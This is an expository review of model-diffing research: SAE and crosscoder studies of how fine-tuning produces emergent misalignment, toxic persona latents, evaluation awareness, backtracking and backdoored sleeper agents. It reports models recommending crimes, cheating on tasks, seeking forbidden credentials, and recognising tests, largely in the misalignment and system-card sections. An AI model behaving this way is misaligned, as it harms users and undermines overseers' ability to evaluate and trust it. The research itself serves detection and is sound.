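Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

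To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents at the model's middle layer. They used a subset of GPT-4o's pretraining text, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then compared the post-trained GPT-4o with its misaligned copies in four steps:

1. They ran the SAE on both models' activations over 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and computed how much each latent's average activation had changed.
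2. They ranked the latents by how much they had risen, averaging over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. They also checked that subtracting these directions reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.
4. They interpreted the 10 survivors by reading the texts on which each one fired most strongly.

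Wang and colleagues call the latent with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" latent. It fires on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona. Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The rise in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of satirical bad advice.

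Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training can easily fit the bad answers by making it more active. This also strengthens the character's other habits, so the model misbehaves on unrelated prompts.

Wang and colleagues number the latents by their rank in step 2. The toxic persona is #10 and the other survivors range from #31 to #573, so none of the nine latents that rose most was among the strongest at steering. How much fine-tuning raises a latent is evidently a poor guide to how much the latent contributes to the behaviour, so the argument depends mostly on the steering step.

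Steering in both directions is stronger evidence than a correlation, but a latent can pass both tests even when fine-tuning has added something new. The earlier toy model writes a new direction on medical questions, which changes the activation to (3, 3, 4) and raises the harm latent from 0 to 3. If its readout weights also become (0, 1, 1), the refusal score is 7 and the harm latent joins the candidates. Adding 4 units of harm to the base model's activation produces a refusal, and subtracting 7 units from the fine-tuned model's activation brings its score to 0. The latent passes every step, although 4 of the 7 points come from an axis that the base model never used. Subtracting only the 3 units by which the latent rose would leave a score of 4, which is still a refusal.

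Wang and colleagues limited steering strength by the point at which answers became incoherent, not by how much the latent had risen in fine-tuning. Their results therefore show that the toxic persona latent can produce and suppress misalignment, but not how much of the misalignment its rise accounts for. They also scored each model on several kinds of misbehaviour, and steering with a single latent did not reproduce any of the resulting profiles, which suggests that the toxic persona does not account for all the misalignment. For example, steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent did lead to factual errors. The profiles could come from a mixture of existing latents or from something outside the dictionary.

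Misalignment was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples removed almost all of the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This would be expected if the original fine-tuning had strengthened an existing feature, which further training could weaken again. But training might remove a small new component just as quickly.

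### Misalignment from a score alone

When a model is fine-tuned on bad answers, the character it takes on may have come from the data. A language model wrote those answers under instructions to be wrong, and thousands of full answers contain a lot of information about the character that wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded insecure code and inaccurate answers about health, law and car maintenance. Significant misalignment appeared in many of these fields. They conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", and that training may be using a representation already in the model.

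The models' written reasoning fits this conclusion. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the misaligned versions sometimes described themselves as another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

The argument is reasonable, since a single number per answer can hardly specify a villainous character in detail, but it is weaker evidence about when the model acquired the representation. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the starting model already gives some of the time, and o3-mini had already gone through post-training. A version of o3-mini trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version, whereas the corresponding versions of GPT-4o had responded similarly to each other under supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the initial model's behaviour matters more when the model generates its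 own training examples. The existing representation could therefore come from pretraining or from an earlier stage of post-training.

### The same search in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models for which other researchers had released SAEs. They changed the comparison to remove the effect of subject matter. For each of three fields (medicine, law and security), they fine-tuned one copy of the model on subtly harmful answers and another on good answers. They then subtracted one copy's average latent activations from the other's:

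$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ over all tokens and prompts. A latent whose activation rises only because both copies were trained on a lot of medical text has a $\Delta_i$ near zero.

Depending on the model and layer, only 7 to 27% of latents changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. Most of the 200 latents that rose most had no obvious connection to misalignment and instead tracked things like conversation structure. Latents for jailbreak prompts, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in every model, and latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Vetter and colleagues chose 25 to 39 latents per model, mainly by their plain-language descriptions, and steered the aligned models with them.

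| Model | Latents tested | Latents that induced misalignment | Highest misalignment rate from steering with one latent | Misalignment rate after fine-tuning (range over three fields) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

The 62% comes from steering a single Gemma 3 latent that fires on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Vetter and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the most misalignment without too much incoherence, so the comparison is between a tuned maximum and the 35% that ordinary training produced. The result still shows that the aligned model already contained a direction that was enough to make it misbehave. In Qwen, no tested latent produced as much misalignment as fine-tuning did.

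To check whether the choice of latents mattered, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random latents from the same pool of 200 that had changed most. The random latents produced average misalignment rates of 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones. A latent's description was therefore a much better guide to its effect than the fact that fine-tuning had raised it. Within the pool, the size of the rise did not correlate with the steering effect in any model, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' rankings for GPT-4o.

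Subtracting latents from the misaligned models gave mixed results. Subtracting one Gemma 2 latent, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three fields. But the latents that were best at inducing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across fields when subtracted. If fine-tuning had worked by turning up those latents, turning them down should have reversed it. Adding back latents that fine-tuning had suppressed often reduced misalignment too. In Llama, adding a latent for the assistant describing its own role reduced misalignment after the medical fine-tuning from 23% to under 2%. Since several existing features can each control the behaviour, successful control by one of them is weak evidence that fine-tuning used that one.

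### Raising the feature is not enough

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the texts these features come from. They ran each model on one million web pages from an open pretraining corpus, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 latents. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 pages for a latent increased that latent's activation in 21 of the 23 cases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned and often produced text that resembled web pages instead of answers.

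For three of the latents, Vetter and colleagues turned the pages into question-and-answer pairs by having a model write a matching user question for each page and clean up the text without changing its content. The highest misalignment rate from this material was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, which produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4% with under 10% incoherence. Question-and-answer pairs based on random pages gave 4.0% in the same model and setting, so the content of the pages mattered as well as the format.

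Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role, and that synthetic answers are an efficient pointer to that persona. If so, the persona's direction already existed, and training adds a rule about when to activate it. The experiments with raw pages fit this interpretation, because they raised the latent without changing the assistant's character. But that result could also arise because web text is poor training material for a question-answering model, a possibility that Vetter and colleagues suggest testing with human-written answers in the instruction format.

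### Backtracking in reasoning models

Persona features support repurposing mainly in the sense that an old feature fires in new places. In the other main form of repurposing, an old direction acquires a new effect. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for this form from a study of backtracking. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning that they stop partway through a solution, write something like "Wait", and try a different approach. The paper studies this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B.

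They collected 300 of the reasoning model's worked solutions and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. Then they ran both the reasoning model and the base model over the same text, and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32. They took these activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens *before* each backtracking event, usually around the start of the previous sentence, in order to capture whatever leads to the decision. For each model they computed a direction

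$$v=\bar a_{\text{before backtracking}}-\bar a_{\text{all}}$$

where the second term is the average over the whole set of sampled positions. The base model only read the text, so nothing in its direction can depend on weights that reasoning training changed.

Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. The added vector and the layer were the same in both models, so the difference must come from how each model responds to the vector. As in the toy model, an old direction has a new effect, which comparing activations at layer 10 alone would not have revealed.

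The two directions have a cosine of about 0.74, which is far above chance, but 45% of the squared length of the reasoning model's direction lies outside the base model's direction. This remainder could be noise, a slight rotation, or something fine-tuning added. The base direction induced backtracking about as well on its own, so the remainder doesn't seem necessary for that behaviour.

Ward and colleagues also tested some simpler explanations. They projected the base direction onto the model's output vocabulary and found that it does not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait". Directions from passages of deduction or problem set-up had less effect than the backtracking direction, as did the mean activation and random noise. The noise still made "Wait" noticeably more frequent, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the activations of a model that has learned to backtrack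 when something appears wrong.

It is unclear what the direction represents. It is active on many tokens in many contexts, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that combine to trigger backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model and describe their result mainly as an existence proof. The null result in the base model may also reflect how they measured backtracking. They counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", but a base model might express the same doubt in other words, or not at all in the kind of text it was writing. In that case, fine-tuning would have changed how the model expresses an internal state more than it changed the mechanism.

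*Represented but misread* (2026) reports more mixed results on a similar question about truth. It argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent about a statement when they answer a question about it. To test whether the representation had changed too, the study copied activations at the statement's tokens between base and fine-tuned models. It scored the answers with d′, which is 0 when a model cannot tell true statements from false ones. In OLMo 2, the base model scored −0.36 and the fine-tuned model 2.99. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations into the base model raised its score to 2.14, recovering 75% of the improvement, so fine-tuning must have changed much more than the readout. In Gemma 3 4B, the same operation recovered at most 19% of the improvement. But copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at layer 11 reduced its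 score from 3.42 to 0.09, so its new readout also depended on changes in the representation.

There is also some evidence of new backtracking features in the pair of models that Ward and colleagues used. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) fitted one crosscoder to both models and estimated how much each of its 32,768 latents contributed to the probability of "wait". The 50 latents that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most both included many that the two models shared. Both groups also included latents specific to the reasoning model, with more among those that lowered the probability. In a test on a single problem, steering with some of the suppressing latents led the model to restart from the beginning or express uncertainty. Troitskii and colleagues warn that a crosscoder's division of latents into shared and model-specific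 is imperfect. Even so, the two studies are compatible, because an old direction can start the backtracking while newer ones regulate when and how it happens.

### Features tracked across post-training

AI developers have used similar comparisons to check models before release, and have published some of the results in system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early post-training snapshot of the model with the final version. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. The company then ranked the SAE's latents by how much their average activation changed on several sets of prompts.

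Latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety were among those whose activations rose most during post-training on prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct. For one set of these prompts, Anthropic recorded activations only on the prompts themselves, so the increase could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being in a test. Activations hardly changed on ordinary web-style documents. They changed a lot on everyday chat questions, but mostly in latents for conversation formatting. Anthropic concluded that the model had become more aware of evaluations during post-training. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to this awareness, the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

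This looks like repurposing, since general features for fiction and fakery became active on safety tests. However, the comparison starts partway through post-training and uses an SAE from a post-trained snapshot, so a feature created earlier in post-training would count as an existing one. A stable average reconstruction error also doesn't rule out new directions that fire rarely.

Later system cards contain less dramatic results from the same kind of comparison. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic inspected the ten latents that rose most on each set of prompts. A latent for narrative storytelling had the second-largest rise on two misconduct tests, one for blackmail and one for framing people for crimes. Anthropic called the significance unclear and suggested that the model might increasingly see the scenarios as stories. In separate monitoring of reinforcement-learning transcripts, it found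 no substantial increase in latents related to evaluation awareness or deception. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found no particularly concerning pattern and contrasted this with Sonnet 4.5. Latents for AIs in science fiction had become less active on the misconduct tests. Interpreting these lists depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic treated a rise in "fictional content" as evidence of evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, but drew no clear conclusion from a rise in "narrative storytelling" in Opus 4.5.

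Such comparisons also provide little evidence about whether a model can recognise a test by the end of training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, and that its outputs mentioned being tested much more often than those of earlier models.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares the post-trained model with the pretrained one. Anthropic took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both models continue. Many of the misbehaviours already occurred in the pretrained model. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were much more common in the post-trained model, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common. Because the transcripts came from the post-trained model, they may already have contained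 hints of misconduct for the pretrained model to follow.

Anthropic then tried to trace these changes to individual SAE latents, with little success. The effect of steering with a latent often changed during post-training, and it did not clearly correlate with how much the latent's activation had shifted. In some cases, a simple text search explained more because it found training data that had directly reinforced very similar behaviour. These findings limit what one can infer from rankings like those for Sonnet 4.5, because a rise in a latent's activation cannot by itself explain a change in behaviour if the latent's effect also changed during training.

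Steering results were also hard to interpret in Mythos Preview. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials that it should not have used. Adding a latent for unsafe and risky code made it stop and refuse. Subtracting the same latent also reduced the misconduct, as the model pursued the task by ordinary means without considering the search. Anthropic suggests that the latent encodes both the idea of the act and the sense that it is wrong. A filter that keeps only latents whose addition increases a behaviour and whose subtraction decreases it could discard a latent like this one, even though it is old, interpretable and relevant.

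### What a search that starts from a behaviour can find

All of these searches favour old, interpretable features to some degree. Step 2 of Wang and colleagues' method can rank only the latents of a frozen SAE, so it finds only old directions. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using crosscoders to find new features. They narrowed their own search further by choosing latents whose descriptions sounded relevant to misalignment. Their control with random latents gave little sign that the pool held many strong but unintelligible latents, but it does not cover directions for which the SAE has no latent.

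Ward and colleagues computed their direction directly from the base model's activations, without a dictionary, and tested whether it could drive the behaviour. This kind of search can show that an existing direction contributes, but it cannot find a new one.

The choice of behaviour also matters, because the base model is most likely to have an existing feature for behaviours that are common in its training data. Villains, sarcasm and people correcting themselves are common in human text, and chatbots refusing requests are common in more recent pretraining data. Researchers also need to know what to look for before they can write 44 prompts that elicit it and a grader that scores it. Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy because they knew the misbehaviour in advance, a grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They expect that longer post-training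 might change representations enough to require other tools.

They tested how much their method depends on knowing the behaviour. In a variant, they ranked the latents by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning data, without using the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still appeared in the top 100 out of 2.1 million, so an auditor who read through those 100 might have noticed the personas without knowing that the model had become misaligned. They did not try the steering step without a known behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, see this kind of unsupervised search as the main purpose of model diffing because it can reveal "unknown unknowns" that no existing test covers.

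A successful search is weaker evidence for repurposing the more often it would succeed if that hypothesis were false. Suppose a search finds an old latent that controls the behaviour 90% of the time when fine-tuning used only old features, and 60% of the time when half of the mechanism was new. Someone who started with even odds between these two possibilities should be only 60% confident in the first after a success. These numbers are invented, but the true success rate in the second case is unlikely to be small, because in the toy model and in Vetter and colleagues' experiments several different directions could switch the same behaviour on or off.

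A more precise test would reduce the old latents by exactly the amount fine-tuning had raised them and measure how much of the behaviour remained. The search for a refusal direction among old latents came closer to this than the persona studies did, because it included a measure of how much of the target direction the latents failed to cover. A similar figure for emergent misalignment would show whether the toxic persona is most of the mechanism or only one way to influence the behaviour.

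## Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

A frozen SAE can only use the latents it already has. Researchers could instead train a second SAE on the fine-tuned model, where a new direction would get its own latent, but they would then have to work out which of its latents have counterparts in the first. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of matching as error-prone because SAEs vary with their random seeds.

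A crosscoder makes the matching unnecessary. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 as one sparse dictionary for several sets of activations, which can come from different layers or different models. For model diffing, both models share one list of latents, and each latent has two decoder directions, one per model. If only the fine-tuned model has a feature, training can give that feature a latent whose base-model direction has a length near zero.

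### Architecture and loss

Researchers run the same text through both models and record each model's activation at the same layer on every token. Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million such pairs and rescaled them so that neither model dominated the training. One of their comparisons paired Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which have different architectures, so the method can work on models that don't share a base model as long as their tokens can be aligned.

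The encoder turns each pair of activations into a single list of latent strengths:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot a^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{ft}}\cdot a^{\text{ft}}+b_j\big)$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, and $e_j$ holds the encoder weights of latent $j$. Each model $m$ then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the common strengths:

$$\hat a^{m}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{m}+b^{m}$$

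So far this is the same as joining the two activations into a vector twice as long and training an ordinary SAE on it. The difference lies in the sparsity penalty:

$$L=\sum_{m}\|a^{m}-\hat a^{m}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\big)$$

The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the lengths of its decoder directions. Without that factor, training could halve the penalty and keep the same reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

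Suppose fine-tuning teaches the toy model from the first section to add 4 units along the unused third axis at the end of every user instruction. At the end of a medical question, the base activation is (3, 0, 0) and the fine-tuned activation is (3, 0, 4). A crosscoder can reconstruct both with two latents. The medicine latent has strength 3 and direction (1, 0, 0) in both models. The end-of-instruction latent has strength 4, with direction (0, 0, 1) in the fine-tuned model and zero in the base model. If its base direction were (0, 0, 0.1) instead, the reconstructed base activation would have 0.4 units along the third axis, where the true value is 0. This would raise the squared error by 0.16 and the penalty by 0.4λ, so both terms of the loss push the base direction towards zero.

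Adding the two lengths separately penalizes the leftover base direction more than using their joint length would. An SAE on the joined vector would multiply each strength by the length of the whole decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|d^{\text{ft}}\|^2}$. With lengths of 0.1 and 1 that is 1.005, so the leftover base direction would add only 0.02λ to the penalty, a twentieth as much. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that using the joint length does not produce latents exclusive to one model. Lindsey and colleagues note that it does give a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents, and they suggest it when there is no need to find model-specific latents.

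### The relative decoder norm

To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two directions. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write the relative decoder norm as the second model's share of the total length:

$$r_j=\frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

A value of 0 means that the latent contributes only to the base model's reconstruction, 1 means that it contributes only to the fine-tuned model's, and 0.5 means that its directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues use a different formula with the same end points:

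$$r'_j=\frac12\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}+1\right)$$

They call a latent base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1, which leaves some latents in no class. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set stricter limits for exclusive latents, below 0.05 or above 0.95. The same value allows a longer leftover direction under one formula than under the other:

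| Relative decoder norm | Shorter direction as a share of the longer, first formula | Shorter direction as a share of the longer, second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% |

A latent classed as chat-only at a threshold of 0.9 under the second formula may therefore still have a base direction a fifth as long as its chat direction. The whole distribution can also shift. In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that it moved towards the chat side because activations were larger in the chat version than in the base version.

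### What counts as new to a crosscoder

A crosscoder latent has one strength for both models, so a crosscoder matches features by when they fire, not by direction. This has odd consequences for the distinction between new and repurposed features. The table uses the first formula to show how a crosscoder could represent five changes to the toy model. In the first four, the fine-tuned model writes 4 extra units.

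| What fine-tuning changes | How the crosscoder can represent it | Relative decoder norm | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the new third axis after every instruction | Extra latent with no base direction | 1 | undefined |
| Writes the old harm direction after every instruction | Extra latent with no base direction | 1 | undefined |
| Writes the new third axis on medical questions only | Medicine latent, with its fine-tuned direction tilted to (1, 0, 4/3) | 0.625 | 0.6 |
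| Writes the old harm direction on medical questions only | Medicine latent, with its fine-tuned direction tilted to (1, 4/3, 0) | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Changes only the readout weights | No change | 0.5 | 1 |

On medical questions, the extra 4 units always accompany 3 units of medicine, so a single tilted latent can represent both. Its sparsity penalty is 3λ × (1 + 5/3) = 8λ, compared with 10λ for a medicine latent plus a separate latent for the extra units. After instructions in general, the extra units accompany a different mixture of features each time, so a dictionary of limited size does better with one separate latent for them.

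The relative decoder norm therefore measures when the models differ, but does not distinguish a new direction from an old one that has started firing on new inputs. Minder and colleagues list this among the limitations of their crosscoders. In the toy model, comparing the latents' directions still separates the two cases. The extra latent's direction matches nothing in the first row, while in the second it coincides with that of the shared harm latent. An analyst can run the same comparison on a real crosscoder, though a large dictionary will contain many partial matches.

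### Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They presented the results as preliminary. The latents fell into three clear clusters by relative decoder norm: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model-specific cluster held between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, or 0.4 to 0.5% of the dictionary.

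Lindsey and colleagues then checked whether each shared latent's directions in the two models pointed the same way. Almost all were closely aligned, which they took as a sign that the latent represents the same concept and does the same job in both models. For a few thousand latents, however, the alignment was very low or even negative. They did not investigate this group in depth, but suspect that these latents represent concepts the base model already had and the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

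This reading only partly fits the last two kinds of change to the toy model's activations. A tilted medicine latent can mean that medicine now also activates the old harm direction, which is repurposing, or that it activates an entirely new one. The cosine is 0.6 in both cases. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who later studied smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, also interpreted low alignment as a sign that the two models use a feature differently. In their synthetic data, larger rotations between the models' versions of a shared feature produced more latents with low cosines. Rotation is therefore enough to cause the pattern, but this result doesn't rule out an added component.

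The model-specific latents were harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues highlighted some interesting ones, including base-model latents for conversations between a person and an assistant that go against how Anthropic trained Claude to behave. They warned that these examples were cherry-picked and that most model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable, though they often found clear ones by inspecting the latents active on particular tokens of interest. Thousands of latents in this dictionary belong mainly to the fine-tuned model, but what most of them represent is unknown.

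### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders could not check the result directly. Within days, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, and released their crosscoder, which had 16,384 latents. They trained it on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half from a general text corpus and half from real conversations between users and chatbots. They excluded the token that opens each text because its activations are unusually large.

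Gemma's chat template often breaks the base model, so Kissane and colleagues marked the turns in the conversations with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" for both models. This kept the paired tokens identical, but they suspected that some chat features fire mainly on the template's special tokens, and those features would rarely have been active in this data.

On average, 81 latents fired per token. The crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations, and replacing the activations with its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model. Its developers considered this good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement.

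The three clusters appeared again. Shared latents, which they defined as those with a relative norm between 0.3 and 0.7, had closely aligned directions in the vast majority of cases, with a few exceptions at low or negative cosines. This time the model-specific clusters were unequal:

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 1,000,000 | 16,384 |
| Specific to the fine-tuned model | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | about 225 (1.4%) |
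| Specific to the base model | 4,000–5,000 (0.4–0.5%) | about 60 (0.4%) |

Kissane and colleagues examined only a few of the model-specific latents. One chat-specific latent seems to fire at the end of a user's instruction, often just before the reply starts. One base-specific latent seems to fire at the start of an assistant's answer. The researchers speculate that fine-tuning may need to delete and replace the base model's outdated representation of conversations with assistants.

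If that is what happens, some of the base-specific and chat-specific latents are two versions of one feature. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues considered a similar explanation for a pattern in Anthropic's own models, where the two clusters of model-specific latents were consistently almost the same size. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and fine-tuning might make it fire on the request as well. The two versions would then fire on different inputs, so the crosscoder would give each model its own latent. When they simulated features that often fired in one model without the other, the crosscoder represented them as matching sets of exclusive latents. When they instead simulated one model having more features of its own, the counts followed the true proportions, so the method does not force the clusters to be equal. The similar sizes in Claude could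 reflect many altered features and few new ones.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

At Claude's proportions, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would contain 66 to 82 latents specific to each model. Gemma's base-specific count is close to that, and its chat-specific count is about three times as high. The counts depend on the dictionary as well as the models, so this difference doesn't establish that fine-tuning added more to Gemma than to Claude.

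Minder and colleagues compared the same two Gemma models at the middle layer, using the same type of loss, and found 3,176 chat-only latents, 14 times as many as the replication. Their dictionary had more than 70,000 latents, over four times as many, but the share of chat-only latents was also higher, at more than 4%. Both groups compared the same models, so the difference must come from how they built and trained their crosscoders and where they set the cutoff for calling a latent chat-only.

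Dictionary size affects the number of model-specific latents in two ways. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several latents for different contexts, so a single new feature can add one latent to the count in a small dictionary and ten in a large one. A larger dictionary also has room for rarer features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that limited dictionary space favours shared latents, because a shared latent reduces the error in both models. Both effects could raise the model-specific share as the dictionary grows, but Claude's million latents gave a lower share than Gemma's 16,384, so other factors matter too.

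The number of exclusive latents depends partly on the training text. It fell by about 20% when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained on pretraining text alone, without chat transcripts. The chat template also matters. In a second crosscoder, with a different sparsity rule, Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens of Gemma's chat template, which the replication had avoided using.

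### Pretraining as a positive control

A low count of new latents means little unless crosscoders find many new features when many exist. Pretraining offers a way to test this, because a language model starts from random weights and most of what it represents at the end must have emerged during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, two models from an open family with published snapshots from throughout training. Each crosscoder had up to 98,304 latents and covered 32 snapshots of one model, from the random network at step 0 to the final model at step 143,000. Each latent had a separate decoder direction for each snapshot.

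Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. The others had decoder norms near zero at first and began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Once formed, most of them lasted for over 60% of the snapshots. Simple latents came first. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and latents that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is expected, since earlier research had found that the second ability builds on the first.

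A rising decoder norm could still be an artifact of the dictionary, so Ge and colleagues checked it against the activations. For each latent in a smaller crosscoder and each snapshot, they trained a linear classifier to predict from that snapshot's activations whether the latent fires. The classifier should do badly if the snapshot does not represent the feature. Its error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norm, so the norm was usually small where the snapshot contained little information about the feature.

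He and colleagues found similar timing by fitting a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. They used the weights that turn Pythia's final activations into predictions for each token. These weights reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, roughly steps 500 to 1,600. Over the same period, ordinary classifiers without any dictionary became able to identify categories of words, such as animal nouns, from the weights.

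Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders with a more elaborate sparsity penalty than the one used for Claude and Gemma. Bayazit and colleagues used settings closer to those of the Gemma replication, with a penalty of the same form and strength, 16,384 latents and 400 million tokens. They compared two or three snapshots at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Early latents tended to detect particular word fragments, such as "-ans", and later ones detected grammatical classes such as prepositions. New latents kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off, so features can keep changing while a benchmark score stays flat.

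Bayazit and colleagues also checked whether a latent's relative decoder norm predicts how its effect differs between snapshots. For the ten most important latents in each of four agreement tasks, they removed the latent from each snapshot and measured how much the preference for the correct verb changed. The relative norm had an average rank correlation with the ratio of the effects in two snapshots of 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. The lowest correlation was 0.32, for one task and two early Pythia snapshots. Their proposed alternative, which directly compares estimated effects on the task, had an average correlation of about 0.95 in both models.

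Crosscoders can thus find features that emerge in large numbers. Fine-tuning is a harder case because it may add only a few features that fire rarely, and testing on a network that goes from random weights to fluent English doesn't show how few features a crosscoder can detect. A better-matched control is a model with one known addition. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this with a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger.

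Pretraining also shows that a crosscoder can treat two very different directions as the same feature. Most of the directions that Ge and colleagues tracked turned almost perpendicular to their earlier positions around step 1,000, yet each pair remained a single latent because it fired on the same inputs. If fine-tuning moved a feature to a wholly different direction, the crosscoder could likewise classify it as shared, and only the cosine between the two directions would reveal the move.

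### A low count at face value

For both Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B, at least 98% of the crosscoder's latents were shared by the base and fine-tuned models, and most of these pointed in nearly the same direction in both. Taken at face value, this supports the weak version of the reachability claim, that fine-tuning mostly works with features the base model already has. It is better evidence than a small reconstruction loss from a frozen SAE, because a crosscoder can learn a latent for a new direction.

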